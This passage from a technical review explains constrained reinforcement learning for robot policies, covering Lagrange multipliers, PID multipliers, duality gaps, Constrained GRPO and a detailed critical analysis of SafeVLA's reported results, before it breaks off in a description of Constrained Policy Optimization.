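The multiplier passes the correct value of 1.16 at the fifth update, but the policy has not yet adjusted and the cost is still 6.4. Because the cost is over the threshold, the multiplier keeps rising until the tenth update, when it is 44% too high. The cost then falls to 0.5, and the robot earns less reward than the threshold allows. The multiplier eventually drops too low, and the cost exceeds the threshold again.

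### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier adds up all past excess cost, which makes the rule an integral controller, and such controllers are prone to oscillate. In their experiments, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They replaced the rule with a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

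$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\ \hat J_{C,k} - \hat J_{C,k-1}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_k = \hat J_{C,k} - d$ is the current excess, and $I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the accumulated excess. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and falls to zero as soon as the excess does. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the threshold. The integral term is still needed because only it can keep the multiplier above zero once the cost has settled at the threshold.

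In the example above, adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.1$ raises the multiplier to 1.25 at the first update, and the multiplier never exceeds 1.34. The cost meets the threshold at update 11, one update later than without this term, but it never falls below 2.1 and there is no visible second violation.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals past randomly placed hazards. With the integral rule alone, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. A larger step size reduced these swings, but it also made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the reward. Adding the proportional term damped the cost swings and kept rewards high over a wide range of step sizes. In one task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

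A suitable step size also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the correct multiplier ten times as large, so the old step size takes ten times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning then looked nearly identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

PID control does not always help. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated driving task, the PID multiplier had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary multiplier. When Zhang and colleagues tried a PID multiplier in SafeVLA, the cost fell slightly on the task of finding an object, from 1.85 to 1.64, but rose from 0.37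 to 2.27 on the task of picking one up.

### What the theory guarantees

The method solves the version of the problem with the minimum on the outside, whose value is never lower than the original problem's. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. In the kitchen example, mixing policies closes the gap. If the robot had to commit to one of the three policies, the gap would be 0.75, because the careful policy, the best one within the limit, earns only 8.

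*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proved that this holds in general. A policy determines how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can also be produced by a single policy. The CMDP is therefore a linear program in the frequencies, even though it is not convex in the policy.

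The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the threshold (Slater's condition). In the kitchen, the idle robot meets this condition for any positive threshold, but no policy meets it for a threshold of zero because costs are never negative. With a threshold of zero, the update also can't lower the multiplier, so a single accident raises it permanently.

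For neural networks, the gap is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error in its action probabilities, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by

$$\big(B_R + \lambda^\star B_C\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest possible reward and cost per step and $\lambda^\star$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With both bounds at 1, a multiplier of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2. That is twice the reward of 1 for putting the mug in the sink, so it guarantees nothing. Paternain and colleagues also point out that many networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network can't represent a choice between passing the glass on the left and on the right.

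Their convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for every multiplier it is given. In a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly each time. With one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. Nobody can compute the best VLA policy exactly, and fine-tuning takes only a few gradient steps between multiplier updates.

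Uncertainty about the environment can make the duality gap positive again. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive when the transition probabilities are known only to within a range, and disappears when that range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants one policy to meet the limit in every plausible kitchen therefore cannot assume that using a Lagrange multiplier will produce the best such policy.

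The classical result also covers only expected cost. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) extends it to CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes, under an additional condition. However, the paper applies CVaR to the costs of individual steps, so an episode with many small violations may look acceptable even if its total cost is among the highest.

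### Why the last saved network may break the limit

When the duality gap is zero, the best multiplier gives the problem's optimal value, but a policy trained at that multiplier may not meet the threshold. At $\lambda = 0.75$, for example, the fast kitchen policy scores as well as the mixture needed to meet the threshold.

Suppose training finds the best policy for each multiplier, and the step size is 0.05. At a multiplier of 0.72, the best policy is the fast one, whose cost of 3 exceeds the threshold of 2 by 1, so the multiplier rises to 0.77. The careful policy is now best, and its cost of 1 is below the threshold by 1, so the multiplier returns to 0.72. Training alternates between the two policies forever. The cost averages 2 over all updates, but each saved network has a cost of either 3 or 1. If training stops on the fast policy, the robot's expected cost will be 50% above the threshold.

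Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example in which an agent must divide its time among three places. They prove that if the multiplier keeps changing while the agent acts, its actions satisfy the constraints in the long run and earn close to the optimal reward. But if the updates stop, the policy at that point may not be near the optimum.

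The proposed remedy is to give the policy the multiplier as an input, train it across a range of multipliers, and keep updating the multiplier after training. A household robot would then have to measure its safety costs while it works, which is hard without a simulator. The cost limit would also apply only to the long-run average, so after a period of low cost the multiplier would fall and the robot would move more recklessly.

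Gradual updates may well produce a policy between the two extremes, so real training need not alternate as sharply as in the kitchen example. But the average cost over a training run is a poor estimate of the final network's cost. Developers should measure the cost of the network they intend to use on new episodes. If they pick the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost out of many, they need to measure it again on fresh episodes, because the lowest measurement is probably too low by chance.

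### Two routes for errors

The safety critic's predictions affect which actions the policy update discourages, while the multiplier depends on costs measured over whole episodes. Errors in the predictions therefore have different effects from errors in the measured costs.

If the critic underestimates every cost advantage by half, the penalty on the policy is too weak at first. The measured cost stays over the threshold, so the multiplier rises to about twice its normal value, which makes up for the error. But the multiplier cannot correct errors about particular actions. Suppose the critic assigns zero cost advantage to carrying the mug over the wine glass. The glass keeps breaking and the multiplier keeps rising, but the penalty for that action stays at zero. Instead, the policy increasingly avoids the actions that the critic does rate as risky.

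An error in the measured cost shifts the limit that the multiplier enforces on the true cost. If the detector misses half of all violations, a measured cost of 2.32 corresponds to a true cost of 4.64. The multiplier still settles and the training curves look fine, even though the robot causes twice as much harm as the budget allows.

Random measurement errors are less serious, because the integral rule averages them out over many updates. An error of 1 in the measured cost moves the multiplier by only 0.035 in the SafeVLA example. A proportional term with $K_P = 0.1$ moves it by another 0.1, which is why Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs to their proportional and derivative terms.

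The multiplier update and the policy update may use different definitions of cost. Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier with undiscounted episode costs, while the value networks that guide the policy update usually predict discounted costs. A collision late in an episode then counts fully in the multiplier update but counts less than an early one in the policy update.

### Training without value networks

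For a large policy, a value network can require nearly as much compute as the policy itself. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) note in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* that the value network should receive the same history of observations as the policy, which means training a second network of comparable size. The value network's errors also compound when it has to predict far ahead.

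Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which SafeDojo also uses, avoids value networks by comparing attempts. The policy makes $G$ attempts from the same starting situation, and each attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, and its policy update is otherwise much like PPO's. This makes the training signal coarser. If the robot grasps the mug perfectly and then hits the glass, GRPO penalizes the grasp as much as the collision.

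Rownak and colleagues combined group comparisons with a Lagrange multiplier to control a hybrid car's engine over 3,605 steps, with a limit on the battery's final charge. Their method met the limit on a sustained basis in 75.4% of cases, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. Besides dropping the value network, they gave a direct bonus to attempts that met the limit, and removing this ranking component made the results worse.

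### Four attempts at the sink

With GRPO, a designer has to choose whether to combine reward and cost before or after the normalisation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this choice matters a great deal. Suppose the robot tries four times to put a full mug in the sink, with one multiplier for hitting the glass and another for spilling:

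| Attempt | Mug in sink | Glass hit | Water spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Combining first means computing $S = R - \lambda_{\text{glass}} C_{\text{glass}} - \lambda_{\text{spill}} C_{\text{spill}}$ for each attempt and then normalising $S$. This is equivalent to normalising each column separately and giving it the effective weight

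$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the column and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined score. All three columns here have a standard deviation of 0.5. With both multipliers at 1, $\sigma_S$ is 0.87 and every column has an effective weight of 0.58. If repeated collisions then raise the glass multiplier to 3, $\sigma_S$ grows to 1.66. The effective weight of the glass rises to only 0.90, while the weights of the reward and the spills fall to 0.30, although nobody changed them.

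Within this group, the proportions are still 1 to 3 to 1, so the update points in the same direction as it would without normalisation. But normalisation distorts the update when training averages over groups. In a kitchen with no glass, the reward would keep an effective weight of 0.71 no matter how high the glass multiplier rises. The algorithm would then learn to reach the sink mainly from kitchens where nothing can break.

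Constrained GRPO normalises each column first and combines the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}$$

Here $Z$ is a column's normalised value and $\lambda_R$ is the weight on reward. Raising the glass multiplier no longer changes the scale of the other columns. Girgis and colleagues make all the weights add up to 1, which serves the same purpose as dividing by $1+\lambda$. A higher weight on one part therefore still lowers the weights on the others, but by the same amount in every group.

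Separate normalisation introduces its own distortion, because it divides each cost by its standard deviation within the group. In a group of 16, the cost of a violation is multiplied by about 4 if it occurs once and by 2 if it occurs eight times. The multiplier therefore no longer sets a fixed penalty per violation, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. Neither version provides a learning signal about a violation from a group in which it never occurs, which is the case for about 85% of groups of 16 when the violation rate is 1%.

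### What happened in the experiments

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two versions in a grid world with lava and a battery that runs down. They set a 1% limit on the rate of touching lava and another 1% limit on the rate of running low on charge. Combining first pushed both rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. A likely reason is that early attempts often fail. If all attempts in a group fail, the reward doesn't vary, and normalisation amplifies even a tiny penalty to full strength. Normalising first gave more consistent results across five training runs and let the violation rates rise towards their limits, which left the policy freer to reach its goal.

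They then fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving at a time. The constraints required at least 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction of travel. The test used 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones, in which the car started from a disturbed position:

| Result | PPO-Lagrangian | Combined first | Normalised first |
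|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision, real scenes | **98.6%** | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| No at-fault collision, synthetic scenes | **89.5%** | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| On drivable area, real scenes | 89.1% | 88.7% | **92.8%** |
| On drivable area, synthetic scenes | 81.2% | 78.4% | **83.0%** |
| Overall score, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | **0.774** |
| Overall score, synthetic scenes | **0.536** | 0.436 | 0.516 |

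Normalising first was better than combining first on every measure in the table. Its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian is less clear, because PPO-Lagrangian caused about a third as many at-fault collisions in the real scenes, though it needed a second model of the same size to serve as its value network. Constrained GRPO scored higher overall in those scenes partly because it made more progress along the route. None of the three methods reached the 99% target for collisions or drivable area.

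In a third experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained language models to give short answers to school mathematics problems while getting a minimum share of them right. The multiplier enforced this minimum only on the training problems, where the models met it. On new problems, models of increasing size trained with Constrained GRPO got 71%, 80% and 89% right, below their thresholds of 75%, 90% and 95%.

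## SafeVLA: constrained learning applied to a robot policy

SafeVLA uses PPO-Lagrangian to train a robot policy in a large set of simulated houses that offer many chances to do harm. Zhang and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025 as the first systematic attempt to build explicit safety constraints into a VLA policy. The trained policy caused far fewer violations than one trained for success alone, while completing about as many tasks. The size of the safety improvement depends on the task, the hazard, and whether one counts violations or the episodes that contain them.

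### A policy that imitates shortest paths

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a policy that Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained in simulation to imitate experts that take the shortest path to an object. The policy learned to explore unfamiliar houses and back out of dead ends, and it worked on a real robot without further training. But shortest paths tend to pass close to walls and furniture, which may be one reason SPOC collides so often.

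SPOC receives the instruction and images from two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one facing the arm. At each step it chooses one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning by 6° or 30°, moving the arm by 2 or 10 cm, picking something up or ending the episode. This fixed set of actions suits PPO because the policy outputs the probability of each action directly. Choosing one action at a time also lets the policy react to every new image. The part that chooses actions has three layers of 512 units, far fewer than in VLA policies built on large language models. Zhang and colleagues chose SPOC partly because it had succeeded in 56% of real-world tests after learning only from simulated data.

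SafeVLA mainly compares its method with *FLaRe* (2024), which fine-tunes a policy using large-scale reinforcement learning and a sparse task reward. FLaRe keeps training stable with small learning steps and separate networks for the policy and the value function. Like SafeVLA, it omits the usual bonus for random exploration. A variant called FLaRe-RS subtracts the safety cost from the reward as a fixed penalty. Both baselines start from the same SPOC network as SafeVLA and train for at least as many steps.

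### One budget for five hazards

The robot practises in Safety-CHORES, the environment with 150,000 generated houses and five kinds of hazard. About one house in eleven is reserved for testing. The robot learns three tasks: Safety-ObjNav (find an object), Safety-PickUp (pick up an object in view) and Safety-Fetch (find an object and pick it up). Training takes 15 million steps each for Safety-ObjNav and Safety-PickUp, and 25 million for Safety-Fetch.

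Training runs 32 simulations in parallel on eight H100 graphics processors. Each simulation contributes 128 steps to a batch of 4,096, so the shorter runs, at 15 million steps, have about 3,700 batches. A single real robot taking one step per second would need 174 days of uninterrupted work to collect that many steps. *SafeDojo* criticises constrained methods of this kind for needing so much experience and for exploring unsafely while they collect it.

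SafeVLA's cost threshold is 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached at the end of its training. For Safety-ObjNav, this threshold is 2.32 violations per episode. Zhang and colleagues chose a relative threshold to avoid picking an arbitrary absolute number, but this makes the permitted harm depend on how unsafe another policy was. If FLaRe had collided twice as often, SafeVLA's threshold would have been twice as high. The threshold is also higher than any owner of the robot would choose.

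On paper, every hazard has its own limit. Li and colleagues also describe SafeVLA this way in their survey, with a separate budget for each constraint. But the implementation adds the five costs together at every step and adjusts a single multiplier, so the constraint it enforces is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d$$

The training command that Zhang and colleagues published with their code sets a single cost limit of 2.31964. In one set of tests, SafeVLA had a total cost of 1.77, which is 0.55 below the limit. The policy could therefore also touch a lit hob in every second episode and still meet the limit.

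The published formula for the policy update has another weakness. The standard approach combines the reward and cost advantages before clipping, but Zhang and colleagues clip them separately. Apart from the division by $1+\lambda$, the cost part of the quantity they minimise is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\,\hat A^{C}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^{C}_t\right)\right]$$

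Taking the minimum is cautious when the algorithm maximises reward, but not when it minimises cost. Suppose an update has made an action with a cost advantage of 1 20% more likely. With SafeVLA's $\epsilon = 0.1$, the unclipped term is 1.2 and the clipped term is 1.1. The formula uses the clipped term, whose gradient is zero, so the cost part of the objective does not push the policy to make the action less likely again. Taking the maximum instead would solve the problem. The training code may already avoid it by combining the reward and cost advantages before taking the minimum.

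### Success and cost on the three tasks

A policy's success rate doesn't show whether it completed tasks safely. In one example on the project page, Zhang and colleagues told a baseline policy to find a bowl and hold it. The robot completed the task, but first it pushed a cooler along the floor, scattered billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm.

The main tests used 200 houses for Safety-ObjNav, 171 for Safety-PickUp and 172 for Safety-Fetch. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average cumulative cost per episode:

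| Policy | Safety-ObjNav | Safety-PickUp | Safety-Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0% / 13.50 | 86.0% / 10.29 | 14.0% / 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.36 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% / 4.76 | 91.8% / 7.50 | 45.0% / 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | **86.5% / 1.85** | **92.8% / 0.37** | **63.7% / 8.08** |

Reinforcement learning without a cost term made SPOC much better at fetching objects but tripled its safety cost. The fixed penalty in FLaRe-RS reduced cost on two tasks but also lowered success, and it did not improve safety when the robot only had to pick something up. SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success rate on all three tasks.

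Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This is the reduction in the sum of the three average costs, from 62.80 to 10.31:

$$1 - \frac{1.854 + 0.372 + 8.084}{12.356 + 7.076 + 43.364} = 0.8358$$

Safety-Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines the result. The reductions are 85% on Safety-ObjNav, 95% on Safety-PickUp and 81% on Safety-Fetch, an average of 87%.

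The Safety-Fetch result also contains a discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues give SafeVLA's cost as 8.084 in the main comparison but as 8.984 where they test altered colours and lighting. They use the first value in calculating the 83.58% overall reduction and the second in calculating the average change under altered visual conditions. With 8.984, the overall reduction would be 82.1%. Tayal and Nambi list a cost of 8.98 for SafeVLA on the fetching task, which matches the higher value. The difference hardly affects the comparison with FLaRe, but it may determine whether the policy met its limit, because a fifth of FLaRe's test cost is 8.67, which lies between the two values.

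The gain in success is less certain than the reduction in cost. The average success rate across tasks rose from 78% to 81%. If the test episodes are independent, the 95% interval for this difference is about −1.6 to +7.6 percentage points. This interval rules out a large drop in success, but it does not establish that the safety constraint helped the robot complete its tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report neither confidence intervals for cost nor the spread between training runs. Some of their other tests appear to repeat the Safety-ObjNav evaluation, which gives a rough idea of the variation. FLaRe's cost is 12.0, 12.4 or 13.0, depending on the test, and SafeVLA's is 1.77, 1.85 or 1.92. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two policies, but they don't show how much the result would change if SafeVLA were trained again from a different random seed.

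Knowing where the target is evidently does not stop a robot from hitting other things on the way. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of SPOC that had no cost limit but received the true position of the target object in the image. This information raised success on every task, in one case from 14% to 60%. With it, the smaller of the two networks had higher costs on all three tasks, while the larger had lower costs on two and about the same on the third.

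### How many episodes were free of violations

An average cost of 1.85 could come from two minor collisions in nearly every episode, or from a few episodes in which the robot got stuck against a wall. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to let the robot into a kitchen. Tayal and Nambi partly address this by counting only successes without a violation. SafeVLA succeeded without a violation in 59% of episodes when it had to find an object, and in 34% when it also had to pick the object up.

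If ordinary success rates in their tests resembled those of Zhang and colleagues, about a third of SafeVLA's successful searches and nearly half of its successful fetches included a violation. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with slightly disturbed movements, nearly half of the successful fetches also included a violation. Tayal and Nambi conclude that SafeVLA clearly improves on unconstrained training but still struggles to stay safe in more complex scenes.

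Such results are compatible with the training objective. The algorithm lowered the average cost to its limit, and the objective did not reward reducing it further. To make violation-free episodes more common, a designer could limit the probability of any violation by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in an episode and 0 to later ones. This limit would work best alongside the existing one, because on its own it would not penalize violations after the first.

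### Which hazards became rarer

The cost per episode also varies greatly between hazards:

| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Change from FLaRe to SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 | −93% |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 | −71% |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 | +225% |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 | −90% |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 | −75% |
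| Total | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 | −85% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five constraints. This holds against SPOC but not against FLaRe, since SafeVLA touched dangerous equipment more than three times as often as FLaRe did. The averages for both policies are consistent with 200 test episodes, which would mean 13 violations for SafeVLA and 4 for FLaRe. Several of the 13 may have occurred in a single episode, so the increase could be due to chance. But a budget shared by all hazards does allow such an increase, because contact with a lit hob counts no more than a bump in a corner. Corners and blind spots account for 97% of the total reduction.

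Blind spots became the largest source of cost, at 62% of SafeVLA's total. To avoid blind-spot violations, the robot has to remember obstacles it no longer sees, whereas it can often avoid corners by keeping its distance from walls still in view. This may explain why blind-spot violations fell less.

SafeVLA was also safer than FLaRe on the five additional measures that GPT-4 had suggested. Their combined cost was 11.14 for FLaRe and 0.53 for SafeVLA. Pointless movements such as spinning on the spot fell from 5.36 to 0.24, and violations involving doorways fell from 1.55 to 0.07. The smallest relative improvement was in falling objects, from 0.68 to 0.19. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the policy learned general safety rather than five specific rules. However, the original predicates cover nearly all of the same violations, so most of this improvement had already been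 measured.

### What happens without the hazards, or with a different limit

To test how much the training environment matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in simplified one-room scenes without the built-in hazards, using the same algorithm and the same kind of cost limit. On the full Safety-ObjNav test, its cost was 5.01, compared with 1.85 for the normal version, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Its cost was also slightly higher than that of FLaRe-RS, and its success rate more than 10 percentage points lower. A cost limit therefore does little good if the robot rarely meets the situations that the cost is meant to discourage, since the cost can then be low during training simply because there is nothing to break.

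This comparison changed two things, though. A robot trained in single rooms lacks practice with hazards, but it also never learns to search a house with several rooms, where it must pass through doorways and remember where it has been. Some of the extra collisions may therefore come from poor navigation. Training in multi-room houses without the hazards would have separated the two explanations.

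Zhang and colleagues also ran the same violation detectors on policies in older simulated environments, and costs in Safety-CHORES were often more than twice as high. This supports the claim that Safety-CHORES scenes provoke more unsafe behaviour. It also means that a policy's cost in one set of houses does not reliably predict its cost in another.

Changing the threshold had the intended effect on Safety-ObjNav:

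| Threshold, as a share of FLaRe's cost | Limit | Measured cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 82.2% |
| 20% | 2.32 | 1.85 | 86.5% |
| 50% | 5.80 | 5.91 | 86.8% |

The measured cost in new houses followed the limit closely, although it slightly exceeded the 50% limit. This is good evidence that the multiplier works as intended. With the strictest limit, 10%, the policy succeeded exactly as often as FLaRe while causing less than a tenth of the cost, so the chosen limit of 20% could have been stricter and still matched FLaRe's success rate. Zhang and colleagues did not try limits below 10%, and it is unclear how far the cost could fall before the robot began to abandon its tasks.

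The adjustable multiplier also did better than fixed penalties, none of which matched its success rate while meeting the same cost limit. SafeVLA's multiplier starts at 0.001 and rises quickly. The cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there, without the lasting swings that a simple multiplier update can cause. Success rose rapidly over the same period and then more slowly.

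The other multiplier rules gave mixed results. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the cost above the limit, so it reacts more strongly to large violations. In SafeVLA, it had the highest success rate on Safety-Fetch, 67.3%, at a cost of 7.99. But its cost on Safety-ObjNav was 3.33, or 44% above the limit, and its cost on Safety-PickUp was 1.65, more than four times that of the standard version. Compared with the standard multiplier, the PID multiplier did better on Safety-ObjNav, worse on Safety-PickUp, and about as well on Safety-Fetch, where it had 63.5% success at a cost of 8.29. Each rule has only one published result per task, so these differences may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

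SafeVLA's training also worked on other robot policies. Zhang and colleagues applied it to EmbCLIP, Embodied-Codebook and versions of them with different image encoders. Across four comparisons in Safety-CHORES, costs fell by 24 to 36 per episode, while success changed by between −3.8 and +6.7 percentage points. None of these policies both has billions of parameters and outputs continuous movements in chunks, as many later VLA policies do. One such later policy is OpenVLA-OFT, which *SafeDojo* uses for all its comparisons.

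### The worst episodes

FLaRe's worst episode had a cumulative cost of 358, and SafeVLA's had a cost of 10. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, so a cost of 358 means the robot got stuck and kept pushing against furniture for more than half of the episode. In a test with 200 episodes and an average cost of 12, one such episode contributes about 15% of the total. Part of SafeVLA's lower average therefore comes from getting stuck less, which is useful but different from avoiding hundreds of separate accidents.

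Zhang and colleagues say that SafeVLA eliminates episodes with a cost above 10. Their analysis probably covers only Safety-ObjNav, although they describe it as covering all test episodes. The correlations and significance levels they report imply a sample of about 190 episodes, far fewer than the three tasks had together, and the average cost of 8 on Safety-Fetch would be hard to reach if no episode exceeded 10. Even for Safety-ObjNav, finding no such episodes in 190 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, or one in 63. At that rate, a household robot that ran ten errands a day would have one about once a week.

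Zhang and colleagues also argue that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it completes the task. For FLaRe, cost and success had a correlation of −0.39, so failed attempts tended to be more dangerous than successful ones. For SafeVLA, the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.014). They count this as no correlation because they required a p-value below 0.01, but it is significant at the more common threshold of 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to −0.04. SafeVLA's failures are probably still somewhat more dangerous than its successes, but the link is weaker than for FLaRe.

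### Tasks that cannot be completed

The policies differed most clearly on tasks that all of them almost always failed. In a set of scenes that Zhang and colleagues assembled with new goals and unfamiliar instructions, the average cost was 71.68 for FLaRe, 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA.

SPOC's cost was about the same as in the ordinary Safety-ObjNav test, while FLaRe's was almost six times as high. A likely reason is that FLaRe's reward depends on success alone, so the robot loses no reward by continuing while it has any chance of finding the object, even if it is wedged in a hallway. In one example on the project page, a baseline policy looking for a rolling pin became trapped near an entrance and kept hitting the nearby walls and furniture.

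SafeVLA usually explored cautiously for a while, then mostly stopped moving if it found no way forward. This is sensible when the task is impossible, but it makes the safety cost harder to interpret, because a robot that stops early has less time to hit anything. Dividing the number of violations by the distance travelled would show whether SafeVLA also moved more carefully before it stopped. In the ordinary tests, it succeeded as often as FLaRe, so its lower cost there cannot be due only to stopping early.

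The test covers impossible tasks in which the safe response is to do little. It does not cover situations in which stopping is dangerous, such as holding a full pan or blocking a doorway during a fire. A robot that froze in such a situation would incur no cost under any of SafeVLA's five hazards.

### One task on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues also ran a constrained policy on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up objects. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they published videos. They give neither a success rate nor a number of attempts, and they did not run an unconstrained policy on the same robot for comparison. The trial therefore shows that transfer is possible, but not that the cost limit made the real robot safer. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on simulation as a primary limitation.

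Picking up an object also had the lowest cost of any task in simulation, 0.37 per episode. Fetching would have been a harder test, because the robot has to drive through a home before it can use its arm. That is where most of the simulated violations occurred.

Harm to people is one of the risks that motivate SafeVLA, but the houses used in training contain no people. Obstacles move only if the robot disturbs them, so the policy can rely on a chair staying where it was last seen. The training therefore doesn't prepare the policy for people who move, such as a child who was in the next room a minute ago and is now standing behind the robot.

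## Trust-region and gated updates as alternatives to a single multiplier

SafeVLA's multiplier changes slowly, and at any moment it is the same whether the robot is crossing an empty room or passing a wine glass. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older method, computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update. ShieldVLA, from September 2026, applies no safety penalty where its critic finds a safe way to continue.

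### A small constrained problem at every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy close to the cost limit from the start of training. At each update, CPO searches for the best policy among those that meet the limit and differ little from the current one.

The difficulty is that all the data come from the current policy $\pi$. The difference in expected cost between it and a new policy $\pi'$ is exactly

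$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often the robot visits each state under the new policy, with later visits discounted. Nobody knows these frequencies until the robot has tried the new policy. CPO substitutes the frequencies under the current policy, which turns the update into

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_R^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta$$

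The last condition defines the trust region. $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states visited. If the robot goes straight past the glass half the time, a trust region of $\delta = 0.01$ lets an update raise that probability to about 0.57.

A neural network makes even this problem too hard to solve exactly. For a small change $x$ in the weights, CPO therefore treats reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic:

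$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x\le\delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c = J_C(\pi) - d$ is the current excess over the threshold. The matrix $H$, called the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly changes in the weights alter the action probabilities. When a solution exists, it has the form

$$x=\frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

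where $\kappa$ scales the step to fit the trust region and $\lambda$ is again a Lagrange multiplier.

Take a policy with only two weights and a trust region that is a circle of radius 0.1. Reward rises by 4 per unit of the first weight and 3 per unit of the second, while cost rises by 10 per unit of the first and does not depend on the second. With a threshold of 2, the update depends on the current cost:

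| Current cost | Change in the two weights | Multiplier | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.08, +0.06 | 0 | 1.8 | +0.50 |
| 1.5 | +0.05, +0.087 | 0.23 | 2.0 | +0.46 |
| 2.8 | −0.08, +0.06 | 0.80 | 2.0 | −0.14 |
| 4.0 | −0.10, 0 | none | 3.0 | −0.40 |

The multiplier jumps straight to the value each situation requires, whereas SafeVLA's would need many updates to get there. In the last row, no point in the circle brings the cost down to 2. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost the most:

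$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

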